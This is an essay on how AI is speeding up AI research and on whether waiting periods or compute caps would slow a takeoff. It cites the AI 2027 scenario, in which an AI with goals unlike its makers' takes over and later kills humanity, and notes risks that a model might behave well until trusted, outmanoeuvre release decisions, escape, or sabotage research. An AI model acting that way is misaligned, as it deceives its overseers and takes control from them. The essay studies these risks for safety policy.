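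Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

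### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI values using AI for research even more than selling it, according to remarks by its researcher Noam Brown cited in the introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

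OpenAI's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to rise less than these measures because research has many other potential bottlenecks. It also reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures only how long agents run, in units of eight hours. The total would therefore include any time agents spent on unproductive work.

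OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, examined where agents still do badly. Agents completed 46% of the research tasks that staff delegated to them and that would take a person two to four hours, according to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026). Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

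The agents are also expensive. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on them, which would come to $5.75 million over 250 working days. Chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time, so heavy use of agents leaves less computing to test the ideas they produce.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

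A model's capability depends on the amount of computing used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that computing. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and m the growth rate of efficiency, so that overall progress is c + m. If overall progress doubles while c stays the same, efficiency has to grow at

2(c + m) − c = 2m + c,

which is 2 + c/m times its old rate. If compute had been contributing half as much as better methods, methods must now improve 2.5 times as fast. If the two had contributed equally, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

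Finding better methods takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has an exponent of 0.5, so doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the next ones take more work. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers must now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, though it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally put the speedup at about 12 times, but this is also self-reported and has the same weaknesses as the March poll.

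A tenfold speedup in research accomplishes more than a tenfold increase in researchers, because a team of ten gets less done than one person with ten times as many hours. Cotra compares the speedup to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside. Hiring alone probably could not have produced the same effect.

The calculation is sensitive to how much experiments matter. If labor's exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.5, labor must speed up by a factor of 2.5^(1/0.3), or about 21, for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast. Anyone who finds that figure implausible has a reason to doubt either that progress doubled or that AI caused most of the increase.

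Cotra expects the effect to compound, because better models would speed up the researchers who build the next ones. If the trend simply continued, superintelligence would arrive within a year. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from METR's assessment, though he notes that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks. He adds that METR was surprised, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

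### Reasons to expect a weaker effect

The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) that AI does much worse at real research than at benchmarks. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in their internal work. Forecasters often estimate this length by converting a model's score on the capabilities index into a METR time horizon. For the same models, these estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

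By that method, the best models available on 1 September should have managed 26.7-hour tasks. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the actual figure for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

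The other OpenAI result makes the agents look more capable than the 12-minute figure does. They completed nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their horizon at 50% reliability is probably an hour or more. An assistant that fails half the time can still be very useful to a researcher if its failures are easy to spot and do little harm. An assistant working alone on a long project must be much more reliable, because one undetected mistake can ruin all the later work. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against full automation than against a twofold research speed-up.

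They also provide little evidence about Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. Naam thinks it is irresponsible for the company to withhold the evidence behind METR's assessment while telling the public that AI may soon double its pace.

Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability accelerated in 2024, but cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The same could be true of the recent acceleration, since METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and its link to broader ability is uncertain.

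Human work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the total gain. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster, the whole job goes

1/((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. With 80% of the work going ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up 3.6 times. Making that 80% a hundred times faster raises the total only to 4.8, and no improvement in the same tasks can take it past five. Anthropic has already run into this problem. Claude writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and employees have more ideas and new projects than the company can pursue. The limit moves if AI learns to do more of the remaining work, and Anthropic now has an AI reviewer check every proposed change as well.

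Experiments also limit how much AI can speed up research, because a large training run takes the same time no matter how quickly someone designed it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge how well supported that finding is.

In his September essay, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model of this feedback, an initial gain of one unit leads to a further gain of g units, which leads to g² more, and so on. The successive gains grow if g is above 1, but if g is below 1 they shrink and add up to 1/(1 − g). On Naam's estimate, g would be between 0.1 and 0.2, so the feedback would add only 11% to 25% to any initial improvement.

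Naam wrote this before METR published its assessment, and he warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. The assessment makes it hard to argue that AI barely affects research at Anthropic. It doesn't refute his main point, since research could double in speed with AI help and then stay at that pace. In that case a company would still gain from using its unreleased models, but takeoff would be gradual.

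### A takeoff that outsiders see late

A single doubling of the pace widens the internal-public gap only once. If AI keeps accelerating its own development, the gap keeps growing.

Suppose the pace of progress inside a company starts at 30 points a year on the capabilities index and doubles every six months, and testing always takes three months. The public then sees the pace the company had three months earlier.

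| Month | Internal pace (points a year) | Public pace (points a year) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 21 | 6 |
| 6 | 60 | 42 | 13 |
| 12 | 120 | 85 | 25 |

The public sees progress only through separate releases. If the company finishes a model every four months, its releases in months 4, 8 and 12 improve on the previous ones by 9, 14 and 23 points. The last jump is almost three times the 8-point jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It would look sudden to an outsider, although progress inside the company had been smooth. The jump would be even larger if the company held back its most dangerous models for longer or skipped some releases, as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed.

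Outsiders might not recognise such a change even in the models they could test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe this problem in a November 2026 METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR's tests of Mythos Preview could establish only that the model managed tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what the tests could measure.

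*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes how a hidden takeoff might go. The story was invented to make a forecast concrete and isn't evidence that events will follow this course. As *Beware delaying public deployment* recounts it, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, that doesn't share its makers' goals. By December, Agent-5 is far more capable than any human, and company and government leaders defer to it. Public models lag months behind, and only the leading company and a few senior officials see what is happening, which is one reason nobody takes effective action. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030.

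By the time Agent-5 exists, a test before public release would come too late. To change the outcome, someone would have to intervene before Agent-4 took over the research.

People disagree about whether events are ahead of the scenario or far behind it. Mowshowitz thinks METR's assessment puts acceleration several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are 111 times those in OpenAI's internal work and 114 times those in Google's. Both can be right, because the first comparison is about the pace of progress and the second is about how long agents can work reliably. But the scenario depends on agents that can run research without people, and Naam's figures suggest that they are not close to that.

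### The harms and benefits of a wide gap

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models could leave society too little time to understand and react to the technology. The four months between Anthropic's July models and METR's verdict on them are a small example of such a delay.

Companies could reduce this harm without releasing anything, by publishing more about their internal models. OpenAI said it published its September report partly because people need to know how the most capable systems drive research inside AI companies. Naam would like companies to compete over how much they disclose. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report. But reading test scores probably changes fewer minds than using a model, and the post describes full public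 release as valuable partly because it makes more people aware of what AI can do.

Disclosure would not reduce the second harm, the concentration of power. If only one company has a model that can multiply its researchers' output, it could extend its lead, and a small group inside it could gain abilities that nobody else could match. The post lists this among the main dangers of a takeoff, because an AI that serves a few people could seize power for them much as a misaligned AI might seize it for itself. Public release spreads the same abilities among many people, but it also gives them to rivals.

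Safety researchers outside the companies would also fall behind. They would study weaker models, so they could miss faults that appear only in stronger ones, and they would have less capable AI to help with their work. Giving selected researchers early access could prevent some of this. According to the post, public models might also help people reason better and coordinate, which would be most useful during a takeoff.

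A policy of never releasing a model capable of taking over would probably fail, according to the post. The model might behave well until the company trusted it, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Competition would push the company to sell something so useful, and the model could escape or be stolen. A reader of the post added that an AI used only inside a company might be more likely to take over than a released one.

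The main benefit of a wide gap is that it gives defenders time to prepare for misuse. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to partners, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. The bottleneck then became patching flaws rather than finding them. A general release on the first day would have helped attackers find the same flaws before most were patched. The benefit of waiting depends on defenders having access to the model and using the time, so it shrinks once they have fixed the worst flaws.

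*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biological misuse than in hacking, because society can't patch people as it patches software. But a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering most defenders, whereas in hacking, security engineers and criminals often ask for the same thing. A developer could therefore release a model with its biological abilities blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable, and keep the full version from the public for longer.

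Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on how strongly AI accelerates research. If Naam is right that the effect is weak, a three-month delay keeps a modest and fairly steady amount of capability out of public view, and the time it gives defenders probably outweighs that drawback. If the acceleration compounds as Cotra fears, the amount of capability kept out of view for those three months grows with every model. The most worrying weapons might then be ones that a future superintelligence invents, and a few months of patching today's software would do little to protect against them.

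## How much a wait before internal use would slow progress

A waiting period slows a company only by keeping its newest model out of research, so the delay depends on how much that model would have helped. On 2 December 2026, Gould and Bostock estimated this delay by simulating waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In their simulations, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

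### The simulation

The takeoff model is a computer simulation in which better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. Growth in computing power adds to progress, but each improvement in training methods is harder to find than the last. A waiting period changes this loop by limiting researchers to the best AI that has completed its wait, which may be weaker than the best AI the company has trained.

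Both delays are longer than the waits that cause them, because the company has to wait again with each new model. Every day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days, and every day of a 14-day wait by 2.6 days. The total delays are still small, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

The mathematician Olle Häggström made a rougher estimate without allowing for this. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control and that progress would stop completely during each 14-day wait, which gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant this as a generous estimate of what Anthropic's policy could achieve, and the simulated delay is less than half as long.

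The AI Futures Project published results from its own model a day before Gould and Bostock published theirs. The table combines Lifland's estimates for two earlier milestones with Gould and Bostock's estimates for superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
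| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Later milestones are delayed more because more models have had to wait by then. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer.

### A worked example

To see where such delays come from, suppose each generation of model requires six months of unaided research, meaning the work staff could do in six months without AI. Suppose also that model *n* multiplies the unaided research speed by 2^n, so model 1 doubles it, model 2 quadruples it and model 3 multiplies it by eight.

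With no wait, staff build generation 1 without AI and finish in month 6. They then work at double speed, so generation 2 takes three months and they finish it in month 9. Generation 3 takes a month and a half, and generation 4 takes three quarters of a month.

Now suppose that each model has to wait two months before staff can use it for research:

1. Staff finish generation 1 in month 6, as before.
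2. They can't use model 1 until month 8, so they spend two months working unaided. The remaining four months' worth of work takes two months at double speed, and they finish generation 2 in month 10.
3. They can't use model 2 until month 12. In the meantime they work with model 1 and get through four months' worth of work. The last two months' worth takes half a month with model 2, and they finish generation 3 in month 12.5.
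4. They can't use model 3 until month 14.5. With model 2, they complete all the work in a month and a half and finish generation 4 in month 14, before model 3 becomes available.

| Month in which the company finishes | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Two-month wait before public release only | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
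| Two-month wait before research use | 6 | 10 | 12.5 | 14 |

The wait before research use delays generation 4 by 2.75 months. If research had stopped completely during each wait, the delay would have been six months.

A wait that applies only to public release doesn't change when the company finishes each model. Customers get the four models in months 8, 11, 12.5 and 13.25. When the company finishes generation 4 in month 11.25, customers have only just received generation 2.

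If a wait of *w* months ends before the next generation is finished, it costs the company

w × (1 − 1/q) months,

where *q* is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the previous one. Here *q* is 2, so a two-month wait costs one month. For generation 4 the cost is only three quarters of a month, because the staff finish before the wait ends.

The delay shrinks quickly if each model speeds up research less. Suppose each model makes research only 1.2 times as fast as the previous one did. Without a wait, the company finishes the four generations in months 6, 11, 15.2 and 18.6. With a two-month wait, it finishes them in months 6, 11.3, 15.8 and 19.6. Each wait adds a third of a month, so generation 4 is one month late instead of 2.75. If AI didn't help with research at all, the wait wouldn't delay later generations.

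The delay grows with each further generation the company builds. If each model doubles research speed, generation 8 is about 4.7 months late. Without a wait, each generation takes half as long as the one before, so the company would finish any number of them by month 12. No real company could do this, because experiments and training runs take time. The wait would prevent it even if these were instant, because research speed would always depend on a model at least two months old.

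Real models also improve in smaller steps. With a short wait and a steady stream of small improvements, the total delay is roughly

w × ln S,

where *S* is how many times faster AI makes research at the end of the period than at the start. Gould and Bostock's 37 days for a 14-day wait would correspond to an *S* of about 14. With the same *S*, the formula gives 159 days for a 60-day wait, compared with 126 in the simulation. The formula exaggerates the effect of long waits because the company can finish several improvements during one of them, as it finished generation 4 before model 3 was available.

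### A cap on research computing

A company could also slow down by using less computing for capability research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of the company's computing from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use this term for the very rapid progress they expect once AI can improve itself. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

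Their hypothetical company's reallocation cuts capability research from 64% of its computing to 19%. Most of the difference goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Research that doesn't advance capability and the classifiers that check for misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. The company keeps its chips and has far more capacity to serve paying customers, so it could earn more at first, though its products would improve more slowly.

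The hypothetical company also trains on some customer conversations, and the computing used to generate them counts towards the cap. This brings the starting share for capability work to 66%, so a 15% cap would cut its computing by a factor of 4.4. If progress were proportional to computing, six months of progress would then take about 26 months.

A one-year delay implies a smaller slowdown than that. *AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) gives July 2027 as the AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A one-year delay would stretch the six months from January to July 2027 to 18 months, slowing progress to about a third of its former pace. Progress would plausibly slow less than computing, because the company would still have its researchers, models and everything it had already learned.

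The cap limits research to a share of the company's computing, so the amount available for research still grows as the company buys more chips. Bodkin assumes that total computing grows to about 2.8 times its previous level each year. At that rate, 15% of the total after about 17 months would be as much computing as 66% was at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold research computing down for longer.

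A model with very different assumptions also predicts a substantial effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats computing for experiments as the input to better training methods. It infers from the steady past growth of both computing and time horizons that halving the growth of computing would halve the growth of time horizons. By the same logic, a cap that set research computing back 17 months would eventually set capability back by about as much.

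This model leaves out AI's own contribution to research, so it rules out by assumption a takeoff driven by AI improving its own software. In the model, a waiting period would also fail to slow progress, because withholding an AI system from researchers would take nothing away from them. The effect of a cap therefore depends less than the effect of a waiting period on whether AI really speeds up research.

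### Caps and waits compared

In November 2026, Lifland and Dean compared caps, waits and freezes. Under their version of a wait, a "lag", a company can use a model for AI research only if it is at least a certain number of months old or no more capable than one that is. A freeze bars any model above a set level of capability from research, however old the model is.

The next table applies all three to the same example. The cap halves research speed at every stage, which could happen if it left a quarter of the computing and speed were proportional to the square root of computing. The freeze allows model 1 to help with research but none of its successors.

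| Month in which the company finishes | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Two-month wait | 6 | 10 | 12.5 | 14 |
| Freeze at model 1 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Cap | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22.5 |
| Cap and two-month wait | 12 | 19 | 23 | 25.5 |

The cap delays generation 1 by six months, while the wait doesn't delay it at all. If dangerous capabilities are only a year away, they could arrive before the wait has much effect, since that takes several generations.

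In the long run, the wait delays progress more than the cap does. The cap makes everything take twice as long, so work that would have been finished by month 12 is finished by month 24, and no generation is more than 12 months late. The delay from the wait has no such limit as long as each model continues to speed up research. In practice, limits on experiments would slow this loop long before the wait caused more delay than a strict cap.

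The freeze starts later than the wait but soon slows progress more. After generation 1, the company still takes three months to finish each model, so it reaches generation 8 in month 27, compared with month 16.6 under the two-month wait. But someone has to choose the level for the freeze and decide whether a new model exceeds it, while a wait requires only a date once regulators have decided which models it covers.

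In the example, the cap and the wait work well together. Under the cap, adding the wait delays generation 4 by another three months, slightly more than it would without the cap. Research is slower, so the company no longer finishes a generation before the previous model has completed its wait.

Lifland and Dean also say that waits have structural benefits. One is that any AI sabotage would start later, as the same group's August proposal described. A wait can also help safety researchers relative to capability researchers. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, for example, safety staff can work with a new model for two weeks before capability staff can. A cap helps safety in a different way, by freeing computing power that safety researchers could use.

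Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that regulators need audited accounts of a company's computing to enforce either rule. Otherwise, the company could do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A wait is therefore probably harder to enforce than its simple terms suggest.

A cap can also be much stricter than 15%. One option in the August proposal from Lifland and colleagues would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving no more than 5% for capability research. The company would have to publish the code and results of nearly all its safety work. This would discourage it from secretly using the safety share to improve capability, since its rivals would learn what it found.

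The November comparison treats the difference between caps and waits as too small to settle the choice, and would support either one if it turned out to be much easier to adopt. The case for combining them is strongest if takeoff is near, because the cap works immediately and allows time for the wait to have an effect.

### How much depends on one model

Gould and Bostock's results agree fairly well with Lifland's, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both sets of results come from the AI Futures Project's model. Dean and Larsen, who produced the estimate for the cap, have also worked on that group's proposals.

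The simulation needs an estimate of how capable AI must be to replace a company's programmers. This estimate was originally based on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in that method. Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be, and people disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially.

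The authors now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, estimate how long the result takes to double, and extend the trend. If programmers now work twice as fast with AI, the next three doublings would make them three, five and nine times as fast. The speed-up is more relevant to a waiting period than the length of a test task, but companies measure it badly, as the surveys at Anthropic showed.

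Bodkin's model shows how much a single assumption can change the forecast. It divides research into small experiments, large-scale tests of the best results, and the real value of what comes out. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI's research judgement improves quickly. Bodkin assumes the same rate of improvement for predicting what will work at scale, where a company can measure success, but only a sixth of that rate for judging which measured gains have real value, because real value is hard to check and easy to game.

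With this change, Bodkin's model predicts that AI will first be able to do nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. When Bodkin lets both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate, the predicted date is June 2027. The 20-month difference is about five times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait.

A later date doesn't by itself make the wait more or less effective. In the w × ln S formula, the delay depends on the length of the wait and how much AI speeds up research in total, not on how long takeoff lasts. If AI eventually made research only three times as fast as at the start, a 14-day wait would delay progress by about 15 days and a 60-day wait by about 66. If AI made it 100 times as fast, the 14-day wait would delay progress by about 64 days. A waiting period would therefore achieve less if AI turned out to be worse at research than expected.

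If the law covered only significantly more capable models, as Amodei proposes, researchers could use small upgrades immediately and the delay would be shorter than these estimates. It would also be shorter if companies found better ways of working with older models.

### Rivals who do not wait

Gould and Bostock's figures describe progress under the waiting rule, so they don't apply to the whole field if only one company waits. In the worked example, suppose a rival is one month behind the leader and doesn't wait. The rival finishes the four generations in months 7, 10, 11.5 and 12.25, while the leader, which waits two months each time, finishes them in months 6, 10, 12.5 and 14. The rival catches up at generation 2 and then pulls ahead, so the field is never more than a month behind where it would have been without the wait.

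Häggström rejects this as a reason for Anthropic to put off longer waits until competitors agree. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Given the arithmetic, though, a company can achieve only so much by waiting alone, unless its example persuades others.

A national rule avoids that problem but leaves foreign competitors free to continue. A delay of 126 days would use up only part of the 6-to-12-month lead over China that Amodei described, even if Chinese companies didn't slow down. The one-year delay from a cap would use up all of it, unless Chinese progress depends partly on American models, as Lifland and colleagues believe.

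A lead measured in months may understate the American advantage. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so on this argument computing power becomes more important relative to a head start.

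Suppose China has one unit of AI computing and the United States has nine, and companies in both countries use 66% of their computing for capability research. The United States then has 5.9 units for this work and China has 0.66. If a cap limited American companies to using 15% of their computing for capability research, the United States would have 1.35 units for it, still about twice as much as China.

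But computing spread across competing companies is less useful than the same amount in one project. If four American companies had equal shares of the nine units, each would have only 0.34 units for capability research under the cap. A single Chinese project with all of China's research computing would have nearly twice that. Parrack considers this objection, as well as the possibilities that export controls fail or that the United States accidentally loses its lead.

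A waiting period is less exposed to this problem because it leaves American computing power available for research. But American researchers have to use older models while Chinese researchers can use their newest ones. If American models are at least six months ahead, researchers using a 60-day-old American model would still have better AI than their Chinese competitors.

### Whether the time would be used

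Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waiting periods wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain for safety work. The 126-day delay they estimate is about a third of a year. If each day of waiting continued to delay superintelligence by 2.1 days, a 174-day wait would delay it by a year. Since longer waits delay progress less per day, the wait would probably have to be more than six months.

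Dean and Larsen think even the year they hope to get from a cap most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that year to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement. The value of the year would then depend on negotiations as much as on safety research.

Companies could also do much more safety research without delaying capability at all. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how late any new capability can arrive. Extra computing for safety can come from two places:

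- If it comes from customers, they get less service but capability arrives on the same dates.
- If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each new capability arrives. But the world also spends longer exposed to the dangers of each level.

In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces it to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%. The best policy Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

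Gan's result suggests that a company could get most of the benefit by doing more safety research, and that slowing down would add little. This assumes that more computing reliably produces useful safety knowledge. Lifland and colleagues are less optimistic about that, which is partly why they want many years of slower progress. The result also depends on the choice of limits, because a regulator willing to accept a larger loss of service to customers could make deeper cuts to capability research.

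A delay alone is a poor measure of safety. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day waiting period delays superintelligence by 126 days whether or not the company gives its safety staff the computing power to study each new model during the wait.
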